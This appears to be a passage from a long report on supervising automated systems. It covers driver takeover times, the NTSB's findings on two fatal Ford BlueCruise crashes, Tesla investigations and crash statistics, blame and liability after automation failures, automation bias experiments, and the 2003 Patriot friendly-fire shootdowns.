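4. **Choosing:** deciding whether to merge ahead of the van or behind it.
5. **Acting:** taking the controls and starting the manoeuvre.
6. **Regaining stable control:** steering smoothly again, without weaving or overcorrecting.

People don't always take these steps in order. A driver can grab the wheel before understanding the traffic, so a quick response doesn't prove that the takeover was safe. Banks, Shaw and Large's review of the ethics of partial automation, *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, cites research suggesting that most errors occur in the seconds just after a takeover. It also cites an argument that researchers need an objective measure of how well a driver takes over, not only how soon.

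It can be especially hard for operators to understand a situation and choose a response when they don't know why the machine can no longer handle it. According to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), operators may struggle to identify the source of the problem and select the right response. An expert whom Puscas interviewed described a similar difficulty in military command centres, where nothing happens for a long time and then something suddenly does. The expert thought it was difficult to make sense of the situation at that point, however good the interface.

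Measured takeover times vary widely. Banks and colleagues report that drivers using partial automation took 1.2 to 15 seconds to respond to emergencies. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers who could take over at their own pace, with no emergency, took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, depending on how absorbed they were in another task and how urgent the situation was.

Drivers with no reason to hurry may sensibly finish a sentence and check the mirrors before taking over, so the longest of these times do not show that people need 25 seconds. The slow responses to emergencies are more worrying, because those drivers needed to act quickly.

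These slow drivers don't show up in an average. If nine drivers take 3 seconds and a tenth takes 15, the average is 4.2 seconds. A car that allows 5 seconds gives more time than the average, but too little for one driver in ten. Eriksson and Stanton therefore argue that designers of takeovers should not rely on median times alone. Designers commonly aim to accommodate 90% of people, which can still leave out the slowest tenth.

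Drivers can take much longer to regain stable control than to make their first response. Banks and colleagues cite a finding that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation handed over control. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. The driver may be poorly prepared for a second problem during this period, though the car isn't necessarily in danger throughout.

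### How far the car travels in the meantime

To find out how much warning drivers need, Damböck and colleagues compared warnings of 4, 6 and 8 seconds. With 8 seconds, drivers performed about as well as people who had been driving manually. Gold and colleagues suggested that drivers needed 7 seconds. These times run from the warning to the hazard, so drivers have to both respond and brake within them.

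At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 31 metres a second. Hard braking on a dry road might slow it by 7 metres a second every second, in which case it stops in about 70 metres. If the driver can't steer round the obstacle, then:

time before the driver must brake = warning time − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The last term comes to about 2.2 seconds, which gives these results:

| Warning time | Distance to the obstacle | Time before the driver must brake |
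|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 125 m | 1.8 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 188 m | 3.8 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 219 m | 4.8 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 250 m | 5.8 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 313 m | 7.8 seconds |

A driver who takes 15 seconds to respond is too late in every row of the table. To address this, UN Regulation 157 requires the car to slow down and stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond to the transition demand.

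To give 8 seconds' warning of a stopped car, the system would have to detect it from 250 metres away. That much warning is easier to give for the end of a motorway, which is on a map, than for a car that broke down a minute ago.

People also have trouble with stopped cars at a distance. On a straight, clear road, a driver might see a car from 400 metres away, or almost 13 seconds at 70 miles an hour. But from there a stopped car looks much like one moving at the driver's own speed. The main visual difference is that the image of the stopped car grows, and at first it grows very slowly. For a car of width W at distance D, approached at speed v:

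rate at which the image widens ≈ W × v ÷ D²

A common estimate is that people notice this growth at about 0.003 radians a second. A car 1.8 metres wide reaches that rate at about 137 metres. At 400 metres the rate is about an eighth as high. A driver with no other clue can therefore perceive the car more than 8 seconds before understanding the situation. The driver then has 67 metres, or just over 2 seconds, before the last point for braking.

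Hazard lights or a line of braking traffic would give a driver an earlier clue, while darkness, a bend or a van in front could hide a stopped car for longer. Suppose a van swerves out of the lane and reveals one 100 metres ahead. A driver who brakes after 1.2 seconds, the fastest emergency response above, still hits the car at about 23 miles an hour, and one who brakes after 3 seconds hits it at about 67.

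These calculations assume that the driver can only brake. Steering into an empty lane may take less distance, but the driver has to know that the lane is empty, which again requires awareness of the surroundings.

### Failures that nobody announces

A system can request a takeover only if it detects that it has reached its limits. If its camera misses a stopped car, the driver has to notice the failure without an alert. In two fatal crashes in 2024, Fords using a hands-free driving system hit stopped cars.

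When the car fails without sounding a chime, the driver has to notice that it isn't doing something it should, and it isn't obvious when to start worrying. Takeover times that researchers measure from a chime don't apply to these failures. Suppose the car normally brakes for stopped traffic at a comfortable 3 m/s². From 70 miles an hour, it would need about 163 metres to stop, so a driver who expects it to brake has little reason for concern until the traffic is that close. Emergency braking has to begin at 70 metres. The car covers the distance between these points in 3 seconds, during which the driver must notice that it isn't slowing, decide that it isn't merely late, and brake.

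Drivers can avoid this problem by braking early whenever they are unsure, but they have little reason to when the car has rarely required them to intervene.

Automation can also hide a developing problem. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot did not realise anything was wrong. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. The pilot had to diagnose the engine trouble and regain control at the same time.

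In another case, in 1987, the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 tried to take off from Detroit with the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speeds, in the wrong position. The automatic alarm that should have warned them failed to sound, and all but one of the people on board died. The crew had relied on the alarm instead of checking the settings themselves, which was a case of automation bias.

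Puscas calls the general problem the "automation conundrum": the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take control. This doesn't hold in every case, and a large enough drop in failures can still outweigh the supervisors' reduced awareness and ability to take control.

### When automation improves awareness

Automation can also free up people's attention. A driver who doesn't have to keep adjusting the steering and speed could look further ahead or check the mirrors. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review by Joost de Winter and colleagues, found that both systems could improve situational awareness compared with manual driving if drivers were motivated or instructed to look for things around them. If drivers did other tasks instead, their awareness was worse than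 in manual driving.

The review suggests that the two kinds of automation differ in what they let drivers do. Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to watch the road to steer, while those in a highly automated car can turn to something else. This explanation fits the 2021 IIHS field trial, in which automated steering distracted drivers more than adaptive cruise control alone.

The review's favourable result rules out the strongest version of the out-of-the-loop argument, that people necessarily lose awareness when a machine does the work. But the result depends on motivation, which is demanding for drivers who have to supply it on their own every day.

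Later work on partial automation has not settled how often drivers look away from the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away markedly more often with the automation on, but others did not. Researchers also disagreed about whether partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload or with much the same workload as manual driving.

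## Crashes under partial automation and who was held responsible

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with the same hands-free driving system hit stopped vehicles on American motorways eight days apart, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) uses the cars' records of where their drivers were looking to show, almost second by second, how supervision failed.

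Ford's BlueCruise is a partial automation (Level 2) system. On motorways the company has mapped, drivers may take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the car warns the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away.

### San Antonio: one second in five

The first driver, a 44-year-old man, was driving home to Houston and following the navigation screen to a charging station. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. Police at the scene found no signs that he was drunk.

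At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a Ford was traveling at 74.7 mph in the middle lane of Interstate 10, where the limit was 70. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. The NTSB could not determine why, but the Honda's driver had about four times the legal level of alcohol in his blood. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the crash, which killed the Honda's driver.

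The car had warned the Ford's driver 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. This is where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Direction of gaze |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

He looked at the road for a total of one second, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. (One passage of the NTSB's report gives 0.4 seconds as the total, but the glances it lists add up to a second.) The monitoring system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Its five-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected a forward glance, even one of 0.2 seconds, so he could look mostly at the screen without setting off a warning. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

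The rough figures used earlier for stopped cars suggest that he could have learned little from those glances. At his speed, a driver who relied only on the growth of the Honda's image would start to notice that it was stationary about 4 seconds before impact, and would have to brake hard by about 2.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. Only one glance, of 0.4 seconds, fell between those two moments. The Honda's lights might have given him an earlier clue. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a witness thought they were off, but a laboratory examination of a bulb later showed that a brake or parking light had been on.

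Drivers without automation also crash while looking at screens. The NTSB cites a simulator study of manual driving in which people who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked for less than 1.1 seconds responded in an average of 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. The NTSB blames overreliance as well as distraction, because the driver understood the system's limits and went back to the screen after two warnings. That inference is reasonable, but nobody can know how often he would have looked at the map if he had had to steer.

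### Philadelphia: alcohol, a phone and automation

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford at 72.4 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45. According to the state police, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius's driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out of his car.

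The camera recorded this driver's gaze as on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, and the system rated her attentive with high confidence. But a photograph the camera took two seconds before impact shows her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object, apparently a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a man copy her posture in another Mach-E and look straight at a phone held in that position, the system consistently classified his gaze as on the road.

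Alcohol, the phone and the automation could each have contributed, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

The evidence is strongest for alcohol. From a hospital test, the NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. Another test found cannabis, but the available records do not say when the sample was taken, so the result is hard to interpret. Alcohol alone could explain the crash. Between 2020 and 2023, around 30% of American road deaths were in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, and few of those drivers could have been using a system like BlueCruise.

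She was probably using her phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, but investigators couldn't examine the phone itself to see whether she was using an app.

The automation's effect is the hardest to isolate. It kept the car in its lane on a long bend while the driver rested her forearms on the wheel, which made it much easier to hold a phone there. It also kept the car at 27 mph over the limit. Ford sells cruise control that follows speed limits, but BlueCruise does not require it, and the NTSB infers from the car's speed that this feature was off. Even with it on, she could have set a speed 20 mph over the limit. But a drunk driver steering by hand might have hit the same cars, or left the road before reaching them.

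Driving at 71 mph rather than 45 also left the driver less time to brake. On an empty road, the Elantra would have come into view at least 524 feet away, a distance the car would cover in about 5 seconds at 71 mph and 8 seconds at 45. At the braking rate used in the earlier examples, the driver would have had about 2.8 seconds to start braking at 71 mph and 6.5 seconds at 45. Because so many other causes contributed, the Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about overreliance than the San Antonio crash, in which the driver was apparently sober and driving close to the speed limit.

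### The drivers who missed the stopped cars

In both places, another driver had just avoided the stopped vehicle. In San Antonio, a woman in a Chevrolet Cruze moved into the right lane more quickly than usual, but without jerking the wheel. Her car had no cruise control, and she estimated her speed at 65 to 70 mph. She saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later, so her car had not been blocking the Ford driver's view of the Honda until the last moment. Someone driving by hand could therefore avoid the Honda in the same place and the same light.

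It doesn't show how often such drivers would succeed. When a car stops in a live lane, the first driver who fails to avoid it crashes, so there will usually be a successful driver just ahead, whatever equipment the car that crashes has. The woman was also preparing to leave at the next exit, so she may already have been thinking about the lane to her right.

The Philadelphia crash offers a weaker comparison between driving with and without automation. The driver of a Hyundai Genesis swerved around the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers. Nobody knows how fast she was going when she first saw them. Her car may also have blocked the Ford driver's view. The Ford's main automation module kept only two seconds of data from before the crash, too little for the NTSB to tell when the Genesis changed lanes. The two drivers also differed in much more than automation, since one was drunk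 and had probably been looking at a phone.

### A car that had passed its tests

Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's cruise control is designed not to slow down for a stopped vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because signs, bridges and overpasses can cause false alarms, and braking suddenly for one would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention this rule.

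Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was on in both cars. It brakes only when the camera and radar together give high confidence that there is a hazard. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, when braking requires 5.

The same model had done well in emergency-braking tests by the regulator NHTSA, by IIHS and by Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer testing programme, but the tests with a stopped car went no faster than about 50 mph. Both crashes happened in the dark at more than 70 mph, when the driver was the only remaining safeguard. This fits London and Danks's account of performance standards well, since the car met the standard in the test conditions and the driver had to cover everything else.

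A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require them to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph they will have to brake, but the standard does not say by how much. The NTSB calculates that if a car can just stop in time from 62 mph, the same car braking at the same point from 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. One study of American crashes put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. Even late, partial braking by the car could therefore have reduced the harm more than anything its driver was likely to do in the last two seconds.

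### The investigations into Tesla

Tesla's supervised system, sold in the US as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is also partial automation, and NHTSA has opened two large investigations into it.

One investigation concerns poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, and it covered about 2.4 million cars. By March 2026 there had been nine crashes, one of them fatal. That month NHTSA extended the investigation to about 3.2 million cars and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that normally comes before any demand for a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* explains that the regulator wants to know whether the software recognises when glare or dust has degraded the cameras' view, and whether it warns the driver properly.

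The other investigation concerns traffic law. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 after 58 reports of cars running red lights, changing lanes against the traffic and committing similar violations, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people. A driver supervising such a car has to anticipate what it is about to do as well as notice what it has missed.

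Individual crashes are hard to interpret until somebody has read the car's data, because a driver who says the automation was on may be right, mistaken or looking for an excuse. In October 2026 a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car with two officers inside. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with driving assistance on, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed this. In June of that year, TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) described a fatal crash whose driver also told deputies that driving assistance was on. The following month, Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reported that a driver had overridden the automation.

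Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in federal records in November, but the records are redacted, so the public can check little about the crashes.

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Researchers need crash rates to tell whether partial automation makes driving safer, because any list of crashes leaves out the ones that the automation prevented.

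The best comparisons use similar cars with and without partial automation. IIHS compared Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. After researchers adjusted for factors such as better headlights, the cars with partial automation did not crash less often. IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience, not a safety feature. There is good evidence that emergency braking prevents crashes. An earlier IIHS study found that emergency braking and collision warnings together roughly halved the rate at which cars rear-ended others.

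The IIHS comparison covers cars that have partial automation, whether or not the driver was using it. If drivers switch it on for only a small part of their mileage, even a large benefit or harm during that time would barely change the overall rate. The cars are also old. The study is good evidence against a big overall benefit from those systems, but weak evidence about what happens while a newer system is in use.

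Manufacturers publish crash rates for driving with their systems in use, and these look far better than the rates for other driving. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, its older and simpler system, in use. It reported one per 993,000 miles for its cars without Autopilot in use, and one per 702,000 miles for all driving in the United States.

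People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose automation makes no difference, and cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and 2 times on other roads.

| Driving | Share on motorways | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| With automation on | 95% | 0.58 |
| By hand | 30% | 1.55 |

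The automated miles look 2.7 times as safe, although the driver would be equally safe either way on any given road.

Tesla owners are also not a random sample of American drivers, and their cars are newer than average. Tesla counts only crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, while the national figure includes many milder ones. However, Tesla includes crashes in which Autopilot switched off up to five seconds before impact, which raises its own count.

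In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles Under Sparse Data* (2023), Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, tried to correct earlier Tesla crash figures. Before correction, Teslas crashed 43% less often with Autopilot on than without it. Adjusting for road type cut the difference to 10%, and adjusting for drivers' ages as well turned it into an 11% increase. Tesla had not published the detailed data, so Goodall estimated the mix of roads and drivers from other sources. The final figure is too rough to show that Autopilot is dangerous, but the corrections are so large that the raw comparison is nearly useless.

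The crash reports that NHTSA collects omit mileage, and they also leave out crashes that carmakers never hear about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Ford's cars send it some driving data, but not whether the airbags went off.

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine carmakers reported fewer than 10 each. Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of many crashes, and 83% of its reports came from these alerts. Tesla may also have more automated miles or more crashes per mile, but the federal figures aren't enough to separate these explanations from better reporting. If regulators ranked carmakers by number of reports, they would penalize companies for collecting more crash data.

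The evidence doesn't show that partial automation makes driving safer than emergency braking alone, or that it makes driving more dangerous overall.

### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the reputation of the technology and its makers by taking the blame when the system fails, even if the operator had only limited control. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic.

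The idea concerns misplaced blame and allows that operators can be at fault, so testing it means asking what the operator could have done and what everyone else did.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a prototype meant to drive itself, with a safety driver to catch its mistakes. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had programmed the software to wait a second before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the emergency braking system Volvo had built into the car while the test system was driving. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

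The safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and its lack of precautions against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. They charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

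Elish's idea fits the outcome better than it fits the driver's conduct. The driver had a brake pedal and was paid to watch, and someone looking ahead would probably have had time to stop. It was not unfair to hold the driver responsible for that. But Uber had put one person alone in a job that people are known to do badly and had removed two other safeguards, and the only criminal conviction was the driver's. (Uber did settle with Herzberg's family.)

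The NTSB's formal findings on the Ford crashes also begin with the drivers. In San Antonio, it named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and said the car's failure to detect the Honda only "contributed". Yet all six new recommendations are addressed to the government or to Ford, and several concern driver monitoring.

### The Benavides verdict

A Florida jury divided the blame differently for an April 2019 crash in which a man driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

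In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. The award was about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. The jury put most of the fault on the driver but punished only the manufacturer, which is nearly the opposite of a moral crumple zone.

The verdict may be overturned on appeal. In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the award, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and want the court at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $129 million if it applies to Tesla's share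 of the compensation. Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that the driver had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

### "The driver agreed to watch"

Manufacturers can reasonably answer such verdicts by saying that they tell drivers to watch the road and that drivers agree to do so. Ford's manual says "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times", and Tesla makes drivers accept a similar condition on the screen before they can use Autopilot. A driver who looks for a phone at 62 mph knows this is dangerous in any car. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a manufacturers' association made this argument in the Benavides appeal, saying the verdict would punish carmakers for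 failing to prevent reckless behaviour. The three attorneys general add that huge awards discourage useful inventions.

The reply is strongest when the driver's behaviour would be reckless in any car, as it was in Philadelphia, and weaker when the automation makes the behaviour more likely and the manufacturer can foresee it. The San Antonio driver had been warned twice in half a minute and still went back to the map. After many trips without trouble, a driver has seen the car work far more often than fail, and a sentence in a manual does little to offset that experience. The NTSB, which has investigated several such crashes, says that warning drivers not to disengage has had limited effect.

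Drivers may not understand what they are agreeing to. Ford did not tell customers in the manual that, above 65 mph, the cruise control ignores some stopped cars. In a survey the NTSB cites, the share of owners comfortable treating their partial automation as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another. Such a large difference between manufacturers suggests that drivers alone are not to blame for these misunderstandings.

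Finally, the agreement is between the driver and the company. Benavides and the men in Philadelphia never accepted any terms, so a driver's promise to watch can't settle what a manufacturer owes to people outside the car.

### Immunity in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible in law instead of leaving the question to juries. While an authorised car is driving itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can take action against the company responsible for its driving. The user-in-charge remains responsible for things the car does not control, such as insurance and whether children are wearing seat belts.

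The immunity ends when the person takes over, or when the time allowed by a transition demand runs out. This leaves a small moral crumple zone around the takeover. Someone who looks up from a film and takes the wheel becomes legally responsible at once, although drivers can need much longer to regain stable control. A court could consider this when judging whether the person drove carelessly, but the Act gives no grace period after the takeover.

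Drivers of partially automated cars get no immunity under the Act, because it does not count these cars as self-driving. A company that calls its system driver assistance therefore leaves the driver liable, and the Act tries to stop it from also presenting the car as self-driving. Marketing that could lead people to think a car can drive itself is an offence unless the government has authorised the car to do so. Drivers have been allowed to use BlueCruise hands-free on British motorways since 2023, but if one of them hits a stopped car while looking at the map, the law still treats them as the driver.

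## Weapons operators who approve or veto what a machine proposes

The driver in San Antonio could have seen the stopped Honda by looking up from the map, but an air-defence crew at night cannot see their target, which may be tens of kilometres away. They see a symbol on a screen, which shows whether the computer has classified a radar echo as a missile or an aircraft. The crew must decide whether the computer is right, and most of what they know about the target comes from the same computer.

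Attention is therefore not enough, because an operator can be watching the right symbol at the right moment and still approve a wrong shot. Hesitation is also more dangerous for a weapons crew than for a driver. An unsure driver can usually brake and lose a few seconds, but a crew that holds its fire may die if the suspected missile is real.

An operator can correct the machine only by knowing something it has not used or by drawing a better conclusion from the same data. An operator who sees only the words "hostile missile" and a button can do neither. If that operator approves everything, the approval step slightly delays the shots without changing their accuracy.

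### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a crew fires at a friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled a missile. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, as when a crew ignores an incoming missile that the computer has labelled friendly.

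In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested how people respond when a computer aid misses an event or gives wrong advice. Students watched gauges while flying a simple simulated aircraft, and some also had an aid that usually told them when to respond. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid's advice contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the researchers had told them the gauges were reliable.

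In a 2004 paper on decision aids for urgent tasks such as military command, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, described how people tend to ignore evidence against a solution a computer has offered, or not look for any. Time pressure makes this worse, because looking for evidence takes time. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) extends the concern to accountability, which designers of military aids may overlook.

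Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain also tested how many urgent decisions one person can handle. In an experiment published in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that flew themselves, and redirected them in flight to new targets. With 16 missiles, the decisions overloaded the operators, who did significantly worse on three measures of performance and lost situational awareness.

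Operators can also trust a machine too little, rejecting its advice in favour of their own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. A crew with this bias would let real missiles through.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task is by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in a journal the following year. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to say whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each participant did the following ten times:

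1. They saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and called it friendly or enemy.
2. They received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.
3. They kept their answer or changed it.

In some rounds no advice came, and the first answer stood.

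When the advice came from an algorithm, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them careful. People who had done well while practicing also changed their answers less often after advice from an algorithm.

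This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears, because the main measure counts every change of answer, including the corrections that good advice is meant to produce. When the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst, so they did not simply prefer machines.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used the same task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. In the easier rounds where an algorithm gave wrong advice, participants could see enough of the aircraft to know better. Cadets followed the wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their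 answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were all at an American academy and took the test in 2025, whereas the public came from nine countries and took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

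They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would be a serious problem for any military adviser. But this figure seems to include rounds in which the participant was already right, the algorithm agreed, and the participant sensibly kept the answer. The public gave 7,020 answers, about 45% of them with advice from an algorithm, and half the rounds were easier ones. That makes roughly 1,580 easier rounds with algorithmic advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis, which suggests that the analysis didn't exclude rounds in which participants had no reason to change their answers. The real rate of algorithm aversion is probably much lower.

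Both experiments probably understate how common automation bias is at an air-defence post. Unlike an air-defence crew, participants could see the aircraft for themselves, and about half the advice they received was wrong. A fielded system is right far more often, and in the flight-simulator experiments on complacency, people stopped checking automation that performed steadily. But a real crew knows that a mistake can kill, so it may take more care than someone answering a survey.

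### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot is a real example of the air-defence battery described earlier, with the same semi-automatic and automatic modes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator.

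The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The aircraft's transponder should have answered the query, but it had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

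The crew also lacked an independent source of information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The crew had followed their rules of engagement, and the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence.

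Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command. One battery took the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered a launch.

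Two batteries are a poor check on each other if the same thing can fool both. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) attributes the false missile to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and led the Army's study of why the crews made these mistakes.

Hawley's account of the launch also differs from Central Command's. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. When the false missile appeared, the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

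If Hawley is right, the Army had added a human approval step, and an officer gave approval without realising it. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the interceptor in flight, but Central Command announced that nobody would be disciplined. A reprimand would plausibly have been a case of the moral crumple zone, since the officer had little time to act and the control was misleading.

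### What the crews had learned to trust

According to the British inquiry, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising general types of threat, but not false alarms or the particular weapons Iraq had. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) quotes the Army's own board, which criticised "rote drills" and said the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

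They also lacked information that the Army already had. Patriot had misclassified objects in several tests before the war, but operators' training did not cover these errors, which crews needed to know about to judge when to doubt the system.

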